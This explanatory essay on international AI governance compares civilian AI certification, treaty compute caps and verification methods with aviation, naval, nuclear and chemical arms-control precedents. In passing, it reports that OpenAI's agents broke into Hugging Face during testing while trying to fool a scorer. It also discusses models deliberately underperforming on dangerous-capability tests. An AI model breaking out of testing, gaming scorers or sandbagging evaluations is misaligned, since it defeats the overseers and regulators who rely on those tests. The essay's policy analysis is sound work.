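*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes adapting the aviation model by creating an International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would certify countries, much as ICAO audits them, and national regulators would supervise the companies. It would cover only civilian AI, excluding systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

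To be certified, a country would need laws that met the organisation's minimum standards and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, it would have to license three things:

- the development and release of models above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk;
- the companies that train such models;
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

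Trade restrictions, similar to those in some environmental treaties, would give countries an incentive to become certified. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Normally a government needs the political will to punish a violator, and hopes that another government will do it instead. Under this rule, the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement might break down if an important market left.

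One advantage of leaving inspections to national regulators is that countries would not have to let foreign officials into their AI companies, such as OpenAI in the United States or DeepSeek in China. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to inspect their companies.

But writing the standards would require secret information. To set a compute threshold sensibly, the organisation must know how much a developer can now achieve with a given amount of compute. That depends partly on algorithms, and developers guard their best ones closely. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons for it. They admit that this would be less persuasive, and it's hard to imagine China tightening its rules because the United States claimed to have good reasons it couldn't share.

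Companies that operate in many countries also have an interest in common rules. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) calls for an international framework that makes national regulations compatible, and two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft. The companies' interest doesn't make the idea wrong, since common aviation standards benefit passengers as well as Boeing and Airbus.

### Why a model is harder to keep out than an aircraft

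A country can turn away a foreign airliner that wants to land there, but an AI model can run on a server abroad and answer questions from anywhere. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the weights of DeepSeek's models were still free to download, so any Italian company with suitable hardware could run the models itself.

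Banning goods made with uncertified AI would be harder still. If engineers at a car company used a foreign model to write part of the braking software, a customs officer could not tell by looking at the car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to evolve. A ban would probably work best on large companies, which have lawyers, auditors and a lot to lose. Their compliance might deprive an uncertified developer of much of its income, but it would not keep the developer's models away from criminals.

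Chips are physical and come from few suppliers, so controlling access to them is a better way to enforce safety standards. But the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China for strategic reasons. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient. If China could pass the audit and still be denied the chips, it would have much less reason to undergo it.

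More fundamentally, the scheme, like the FAA's ratings, would not work on the most powerful countries. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, its other members would have to give up American models, and few would. The scheme therefore looks more useful against a smaller country that tried to attract developers with weak rules. That would be worthwhile, but it would not make AI development in the United States or China any safer.

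### What would the auditors check?

ICAO's auditors can check a country against thousands of technical standards, but AI has no comparable set. In joint exercises, the safety institutes found that small differences in how testers run an evaluation can change the result. No test can yet show that a frontier model is safe, and the rules in force in 2026 do not even address the same dangers.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires before release | Government's role |
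|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union, AI Act** | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing the model, and assessing and reducing serious risks | The AI Office can demand information, test models itself and, since August 2026, impose fines |
| **California, SB 53** | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties on developers earning over $500 million a year | Publishing a safety framework and a report on each new model | The attorney general can sue; no official has to approve a release |
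| **China, generative AI rules** | Services for the public that could influence opinion | Testing for banned and harmful content, and registering the service | The internet regulator can refuse registration |

The European and Californian rules overlap a fair amount, since both make developers consider catastrophic risks. China's rules concentrate on the content chatbots show the public, including political content the government forbids. A European regulator would learn very little from a certificate issued under these Chinese rules about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An American developer's safety framework would not satisfy the Chinese regulator either.

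An AI organisation could still begin with the parts of ICAO's audit that need no agreed test. It could ask whether a country has a law on frontier AI, whether a named authority enforces it, whether that authority employs people who understand the models, and whether it can order a developer to fix or withdraw one. The United States, for example, would do badly on the first question because it has no federal law requiring safety tests before a frontier model's release.

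ICAO's experience suggests that in such an audit, scores on laws and staffing would probably rise faster than scores on fixing problems, so a good average might be misleading. Visits every ten years would also be too infrequent for AI, where a regulator's knowledge can go out of date in a few months. Trager and colleagues want the standards updated rapidly, but they also thought governments could settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. More than three years after their report, the organisation does not exist.

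Auditors would also have to examine what happens before a model is released. An airliner carries no passengers until a regulator has certified it, so certification comes before most of the danger. But AI models can do harm before they are approved, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Even a country with a good system for approving finished models could miss such an escape unless its rules also covered how developers train and test models in their own data centres.

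## What a treaty limits and how the limit is kept current

Governments that want to restrict how developers train their models can rarely limit danger directly, so they limit a quantity that stands in for it. A good proxy rises with the danger, can be counted the same way by both sides, and is hard to get around. Even a good proxy can fail as technology changes, so a treaty's procedure for revising its limits matters too.

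### Capping battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship or battlecruiser could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet.

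Even tonnage needed a definition, because a ship weighs more with full tanks. The negotiators defined it as the ship's weight with its crew, weapons and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap the number of cruisers or their total tonnage. Few cruisers had been that large before, but all five navies soon built ships close to the maximum. Aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons did not count as carriers under the treaty, so Japan designed one below that weight.

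Closing these gaps took a new treaty. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927, but in London in 1930, Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to cap their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept those ceilings. The London treaty set separate limits for "heavy" cruisers, those with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan then built large "light" cruisers with guns of exactly that size, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after it had left the treaty system.

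### Counting explosions and warheads

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped nuclear weapons tests at 150 kilotons. Because engineers cannot predict a test's yield exactly, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. In 1976 they applied the same cap to nuclear explosions for civil engineering, because otherwise either side could have disguised a larger weapons test as a project such as digging a canal.

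The 150-kiloton cap applied to tests, so it limited warheads only indirectly. The United States developed the W-88, which has an estimated yield of more than 450 kilotons, in the 1980s, when it had promised to test nothing above 150. Its engineers tested at lower yields and calculated how the warhead would perform at full yield. But the two countries never had to revise the number, because a 150-kiloton explosion was as destructive in 1990 as in 1974.

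New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two sides counted the actual warheads on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead. A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so either side could legally have more than 1,550 weapons ready for use. The bomber rule was inaccurate but simple to apply, since bombers are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons.

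A joint commission could adjust New START's technical procedures without ratification, but not its main limits. Either side could bring up a new kind of strategic weapon for discussion in the commission, though the other did not have to accept limits on it. Russia agreed that the treaty covered Avangard, a hypersonic glider carried on an existing type of missile, but did not accept limits on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

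### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemicals according to their purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and has an amount that fits that use. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and open to inspection. The strictest list includes sarin and mustard gas, and a state may hold at most one tonne of the chemicals on it. Chlorine is on none of the lists because industry needs huge amounts of it, but using it to kill people is still illegal.

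The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals are easier to change than the convention itself. If the Executive Council recommends a change, it is adopted unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case all the members decide. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Members added Novichoks to the strictest list in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The convention's general ban on chemical weapons already covered Novichoks during that time.

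### Adjusting limits without ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure for changing its main limits. Its members can vote to "adjust" the permitted amount of a chemical the protocol already covers. They try to reach consensus, but two thirds can adopt an adjustment if they include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change binds every member, including any that voted against it, about six months after official notification, without ratification.

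Members of the Montreal Protocol first agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. The 1990 adjustment entered into force in about eight months.

Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016, members adopted an amendment for hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, and the United States ratified it six years later. Governments could agree to adjustments in advance because they already knew which chemicals were involved, and only the amounts and dates could change.

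Producers were also finding substitutes for CFCs, so tighter limits became cheaper to meet. AI developers have no obvious substitute for large training runs. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, adds that the CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time of the protocol, while the chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market with a company's share value exaggerates the gap, but AI is certainly the larger industry.

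### Limits in the superintelligence draft

Training compute can be counted in much the same way as tonnage. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, and engineers who follow the same rules should get similar totals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that uses this measure, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition with the limits below. An "H100-equivalent" is computing speed equal to that of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, whatever chips provide it.

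| Activity | Consequence |
|---|---|
| **Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Prohibited |
| **Further training above 10²³ FLOP on a model that predates the agreement** | Prohibited |
| **Other training above 10²² FLOP** | The government reports the run in advance, with its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only approved techniques |
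| **Training below 10²² FLOP** | No report or approval |
| **More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster** | The chips must be in a declared facility, under monitoring |

The coalition's technical body could also pause an approved run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology or self-driving cars, but either the United States or China could veto an exception.

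Treaty drafters have to anticipate evasion even when they define FLOP. Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, so developers might argue that a low-precision operation should count for less. Scher and colleagues would count operations either as performed or as their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever total is higher.

The chip limit supports the compute limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer could use many small clusters instead, so the draft also forbids linking them or using them for prohibited training.

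From the start, the main cap was below the compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Unlike the navies of 1922, which had to scrap ships, developers could keep their existing models, but they could not train them much further.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. In August 2025 Scher described a threshold of eight H100-equivalents, half the later figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set an absolute cap on training compute. These caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The proposals have different aims, but the range also suggests how little anyone knows about the amount of training compute at which AI becomes dangerous.

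The draft also includes a ban based on purpose, under which no party may develop superintelligence by any means. Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to develop it. Without this presumption the ban would be very hard to apply, because nobody can examine a half-trained model and tell whether it will become a superintelligence, whereas a chemical weapon such as sarin has a known formula. The draft also bans research that would make AI models more capable or cheaper to train. That would cover a lot of ordinary computer science, so somebody would have to decide case by case what was banned.

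The list of approved techniques works the opposite way from New START. New kinds of weapon stayed outside that treaty until both sides agreed to include them, whereas a developer could not use a new training technique in a monitored run until the technical body approved it. This guards against loopholes much better, but it would also delay techniques that make models safer.

### A threshold without a number

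The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 leaves the compute threshold to national AI safety institutes. The institutes would set it, revise it and decide how to calculate it, and could add measures other than compute.

Crossing the threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's information security and risk management, but it would not be a violation. Public testers would examine the model during training, with some access to its inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member governments would have to ensure that development paused.

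Developers would find this much easier to accept, since they could keep building larger models as long as the models pass. But the limit would then depend on the audits, which in the superintelligence draft mainly supplement a fixed cap. Leaving out a numerical threshold also postpones the hardest part of the negotiation. The institutes answer to governments, so American and Chinese institutes might disagree about the threshold just as their diplomats would.

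### How fast a fixed cap drifts

A FLOP, unlike a kiloton, achieves more every year as training methods and data improve. Finke points out that even a compute limit below what developers commonly use would therefore not pause AI development.

If training becomes g times more efficient each year, a fixed compute cap C will allow as much training after t years as C × gᵗ would allow today. If g is 3, the same compute provides 3² = 9 times as much effective training after two years. If g is 6, it provides 36 times as much. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, governments would have to divide the cap by gᵗ.

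The superintelligence draft sets the prohibited level at 100 times the level at which monitoring begins. Once efficiency has improved a hundredfold, a developer could get the result of a prohibited run while staying below the monitoring level, without telling anyone. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective training allowed after two years | Cap needed after two years to offset the gain | Time until an unmonitored run matches a run at the original cap |
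|---|---|---|---|
| **3 times** | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| **6 times** | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| **60 times** | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

The chip limit weakens too. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold each year, then after two years 16 H100s could do in about three weeks what would have taken them two years at the start.

Nobody knows which row is right. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. As a check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate by looking for newer models that match an older one's ability with less compute. The result depends on which benchmarks define "ability", and a small model that does well on them may be worse at other things. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute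 needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 within the 10²⁴ FLOP cap by about December 2025, a month after the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3 caused no catastrophe, so the cap may still have been low enough, but much of the safety margin was already gone.

The table is based on progress continuing at the old rate. A cap would probably slow progress, because developers could no longer try new methods in very large runs. The draft's ban on research is meant to slow it further. Without that ban, a fixed cap would only delay the most capable models.

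### More computing after training

A training cap also misses inference compute, the computing a developer uses to run a finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by having it try many times and keeping the best answer. If a model finds a working cyberattack in 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one. Repeated attempts are particularly useful for hacking, because the attacker can easily see which one worked. They help much less when checking an answer is slow, as in biology.

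Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with much less compute. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore typically take less than 10²² FLOP and need no approval under the superintelligence draft.

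The computer scientist Sara Hooker concludes from problems like these that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She is probably right about thresholds that legislators write into law and then don't update. Her criticism applies less to a threshold that officials can change quickly, or to one used only to select models for closer review.

### Lower the cap or test the models?

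The simplest way to correct for drift is to lower the cap every year. Governments could agree on a schedule in advance, as they did for CFCs. But if they divided the cap by 3 each year while efficiency rose sixfold, the allowed effective training would still double every year. If efficiency rose more slowly than they expected, they would ban runs that had become no more dangerous. Lowering the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²² FLOP would also extend it from a handful of companies to universities and small firms. Smaller clusters are harder to find as well, and *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

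Capability tests avoid some of this because they measure something closer to the danger. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already define levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards. A good test can also include fine-tuning and extra inference compute, so it can catch a small model that has become dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. By the time a dangerous model fails a safety test, it already exists and somebody could steal it.

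Results also depend on how testers run the test, as the safety institutes found in their joint exercises. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because it may answer biology questions and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He wants tests that could persuade a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help. Such a trial would be slow, and a developer might have a new model before it finished.

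The first half of Righetti's argument depends on the model trying to do well on the tests. Under a treaty, developers would want low scores on dangerous abilities, and could train a model to do badly on the tests it was likely to face. A model might also underperform deliberately without being trained to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool a scorer, although they were trying to look honest rather than incapable. Finke notes that nobody has yet defined capability levels that would withstand deliberate manipulation, and prefers a compute limit that governments can relax later.

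Governments could combine the two methods. A compute cap would apply before training, and tests of the models trained under it would show whether the cap was still low enough. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes such tests. It is a version of MIRI's draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of the institute's leaders. Since a low score is much easier to fake than a high one, a worryingly high score should be enough to lower the cap, but governments should not raise it because of a low score alone.

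Somebody must still have the power to lower the cap. In both versions of the draft, the head of the technical staff can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a council approves it. The council in Scher and colleagues' version initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto, so a government whose companies were benefiting from the drift could withhold approval until the change lapsed. The council in the If Anyone Builds It version has 15 members and decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus. That is closer to the Montreal Protocol, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on AI.

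A schedule of automatic cuts could keep the veto and make it less harmful. If the cap fell every year unless both governments agreed to halt the cuts, neither could keep it high by refusing to vote. But they would have to accept the whole schedule at the outset, when they know least about how fast training will improve.

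## Verification and inspection

A compute cap will only last if each government can tell whether the other is complying. Arms-control verification usually has four steps. A state declares what it has, and others monitor it remotely, for instance by satellite. Inspectors visit to compare the declaration with what is there. Then someone judges whether any mismatch is a mistake or a violation.

Declarations are useful even if a country might lie, because detailed lies are easier to expose. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that if a country reports only its total number of missiles, a rival must know about many of its bases to prove the figure false, but if it reports a figure for each base, one visit may be enough. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, and the first inspections showed that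 it had processed more.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that was still legal. The first stages of the two looked very similar, and satellites could not show which missile was inside a closed railway wagon, so the treaty let the United States station up to 30 inspectors outside the factory. The Soviet Union likewise stationed inspectors outside a plant in Utah where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

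American inspectors could check what left the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk without entering it. A monitored fence ensured that anything large enough to contain a banned missile could leave only through an agreed gate, where the inspectors could measure it and, if necessary, X-ray it. In March 1990, however, Soviet officials sent missiles out before the Americans had X-rayed them, because the two sides disagreed about how to use the new scanner.

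Inspections under the INF Treaty lasted thirteen years, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. The most serious known violation came after the inspections ended. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, about five years after Russia began developing it. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, because Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of these missiles five years after the accusation. An AI training run can finish in three months, so five years would be far too long to wait for a violation to be identified.

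### Eighteen inspections a year

New START had no permanent monitors, reportedly because they had been expensive and not very useful. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and the country that owned it had to notify the other when it moved. Inspectors then checked whether these records were accurate. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites.

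An inspection team gave at least 32 hours' notice of its arrival but named the base only after landing. The base then had to stop moving missiles. Its officers told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts covered its warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. Since the inspectors could pick any missile, a false entry anywhere in the records might be discovered.

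The United States and Russia made 328 on-site inspections under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits, according to Wasil and colleagues' case studies. But satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a missile, so neither government could be sure the other was keeping to the limits.

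### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA specifies how much nuclear material a state could divert from reactors or fuel plants before inspectors must be able to detect it, and how soon they must do so. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, for example 8 kilograms of plutonium. *Timely detection* means noticing the loss before the state could finish the bomb. Inspectors therefore visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how close the material is to being usable in a weapon.

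Baker reports that critics think both measures are too generous. They argue that a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of the official quantity, and that modern enrichment plants work much faster than the intervals allow for.

The agency can't measure everything, so it aims to detect a diversion of the most sensitive material with a probability of 90 to 95%. A state might empty a few containers or take a little from many, so inspectors make quick measurements of many containers and precise ones of a random sample. Between visits, they rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals. If nobody has opened a container, the last count still holds. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Its verification budget in 2022 was about $150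 million.

No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreements. Inspections may have deterred them. However, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under those agreements, so inspections may partly have moved the cheating to undeclared sites.

### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

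The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors. They visit chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

Any member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of almost any site. The suspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice and has no right under the convention to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it. These powers are strong, but no state has used them since the convention entered into force in 1997.

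Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states don't make such requests when the violator has a great power as its patron. That fits Syria, which Russia protected, but it can't explain every case. An accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it may provoke a challenge against itself. The inspected state can wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives before admitting it to the site, and finding nothing then would embarrass the accuser and make the suspect look innocent. The United States has also weakened the procedure through its law implementing the convention, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

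Governments have found less confrontational methods than challenge inspections. In Syria, the OPCW used fact-finding missions, which the government had agreed to receive. No government has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, so the first request would be a dramatic accusation, which probably makes every government more reluctant to make it.

### Who sends the inspectors?

New START's inspectors worked for the two governments, while IAEA and OPCW inspectors work for an international organisation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied how common each arrangement is, using 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties, dated 1959 to 2015, in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. Their study and the centre's comparison of 128 agreements both came from the two-day sprint in April.

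| | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanisms using an institution's inspectors** | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| **Clauses forbidding interference with satellites and other national technical means** | 10 | 0 |
| **Clauses forbidding concealment from them** | 7 | 0 |

In bilateral treaties, states inspect each other 95% of the time. This is easy for two governments to arrange but would be hard for a hundred. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other do.

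Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as the main method and visits as a backup. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, since more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors. The numbers are also small, so a share of 4.9% could mean two mechanisms out of 41, and several mechanisms can come from one treaty. Each mechanism counts once, whether inspectors have used it thousands of times or never.

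An AI agreement might well begin with only the United States and China. Bilateral agreements would then be the better guide, and the two governments could start by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites. A new inspection body could come later, when other countries joined.

### A device that answers one question

Counting covered warheads works only if the objects under the covers are warheads. Inspectors could check this by measuring the objects' radiation, but a full measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design.

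Physicists have designed information barriers that let inspectors check nuclear material without seeing the measurements. A radiation detector and a small computer sit inside a sealed box next to the object. The computer compares the measurement with values both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium. It then shows the inspectors only a green light for yes or a red light for no, and erases the data.

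Neither side would trust a measuring device that the other had built alone. The warhead's owner would worry that it recorded secrets, and the inspectors would worry that it always indicated a pass. One solution is for both sides to build several identical devices together from simple parts. The inspectors then pick one at random for the measurement and another to take apart. In 2019, researchers at Princeton described a prototype that used a 1970s processor of the kind found in early home computers. They chose it because its circuits are simple enough to examine and its makers had no reason to hide anything in it that would affect warhead inspections.

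American and Russian laboratories demonstrated a jointly developed information barrier in Russia in 2009, and Britain and Norway built one too, but no treaty has used one to count warheads. An information barrier also confirms only the properties it tests for, so a lump of plutonium with those properties could pass without being part of a weapon.

### From warheads to chips

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, also wants a country to be able to show a rival that it is following the rules on AI while both keep their most important secrets. No agreement yet limits frontier AI, so nobody has used any of the methods below to verify one.

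| Method | Usable in 2026 | Prototype or proposal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Serial numbers, sales and customs records, counting by hand | Chips that prove where they are | Chips sold or smuggled before tracking began |
| **Satellites and power data** | Commercial images, heat readings, grid records | Reliable estimates of computation from power use | Small or disguised sites; the purpose of the computing |
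| **Checks on computation** | Secure processing on some AI chips | Tamper-proof monitors, a neutral data centre, limits on links between chips | Work done on chips outside the system |
| **Inspection** | Counting chips, reading documents, seals and cameras | Agreed ways to check code without copying it | Undeclared sites and convincing false records |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | National laws protecting some employees | A protected channel to a foreign or international inspector | Small, loyal or frightened teams |

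Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a chip registry could begin at their factories. Baker suggests watching the factory gates much as inspectors did at Votkinsk. Later, inspectors at a data centre would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Chips already in use would be harder to register because their owners would have to declare them. The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above its limit of 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared facility, which seems very optimistic.

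*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a chip could report its location. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method fails if somebody extracts the key. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025, but a treaty would need a version that the chip's owner could not turn off.

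### What can a satellite see?

Big data centres are hard to hide, since they need cooling equipment, power lines and a lot of construction. Finke cites about 4 months as the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months as the fastest planned build of one using a gigawatt. Satellites would therefore have months to spot a new one. But a developer who started a prohibited run in an existing building would give no such warning.

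The lower a government sets the compute cap, the less satellites and power records can help outsiders verify compliance. By a rough estimate, 128 H100s working at full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. If each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster needs about 180 kilowatts, which a large supermarket might use. Reaching a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take a thousand times as many chips and 180 megawatts, enough for a small city.

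In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose combining such data with customs and banking records, which may show large purchases of chips. They admit that a determined state could disguise its sites or spread the work over smaller ones. Purchase records also can't show how the chips were later used.

### What are the chips computing?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could record the hours its chips work. Its operator would have to prove what most of those hours were used for, leaving too few unexplained hours for a prohibited run.

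A rough calculation shows how demanding this could be. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. At full speed, about 280,000 chip-hours are enough for 10²⁴ FLOP, so under a cap at that level the operator would have to account for nearly 99% of the total. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the data centre could not reach the cap in 90 days, and inspectors would only need to check that it was not working with others.

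*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes using cryptographic commitments to check the accounts without seeing a company's secrets. Software reduces the code and data from a run to a short string, which the company hands over. The string doesn't reveal the code or data, but it no longer matches if anyone changes either. Later, the company sends the originals to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. The centre serves as an information barrier on a much larger scale, because its computers confirm that the string matches, test whether the run obeyed the rules, and report only the result.

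There are two ways to produce the strings. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets approved code process data that neither side can read. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a well-funded government. The other puts new monitoring hardware in the cables and switches around the chips. Harack and colleagues think the two countries could design and install this hardware in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. The monitoring hardware can be slow and simple, like the 1970s processor in the warhead detector, so the two sides could make it together in an older factory.

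A cruder check does not require access to the code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange very large updates, while a chip answering a user's question sends only a little text. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips, but only slow ones to anything outside it. The group could then serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think modest changes to existing equipment would be enough. The method would become less reliable if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

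Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reached this view even while assuming rapid improvement in algorithms and training spread over many small sites, which would make verification harder. Verification would still depend on a neutral data centre, which nobody has built, and on security that can withstand the world's best hackers. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the technology and say that most methods need years of research. They would make up for missing technology with more physical access, which governments may like even less. The tools were still at an early stage in April 2026, when Harack wrote about what they "could" do. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo asks governments to support the development of these tools.

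Harack and colleagues are less optimistic about AI-enabled weapons. They expect checks on them to remain limited even after five years, because the weapons move around and armies will not want foreigners examining them.

### Inspectors and insiders

Visits to a developer's offices could reveal things that chips don't record, such as staff ignoring their own safety rules. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors review code, check whether the company ran the tests it promised, and interview key staff in person. These private interviews matter because a government that wants to hide something can block an employee's calls and emails.

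Whistleblowers can also expose a project that every technical method has missed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money shared $83 million. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers at frontier AI developers.

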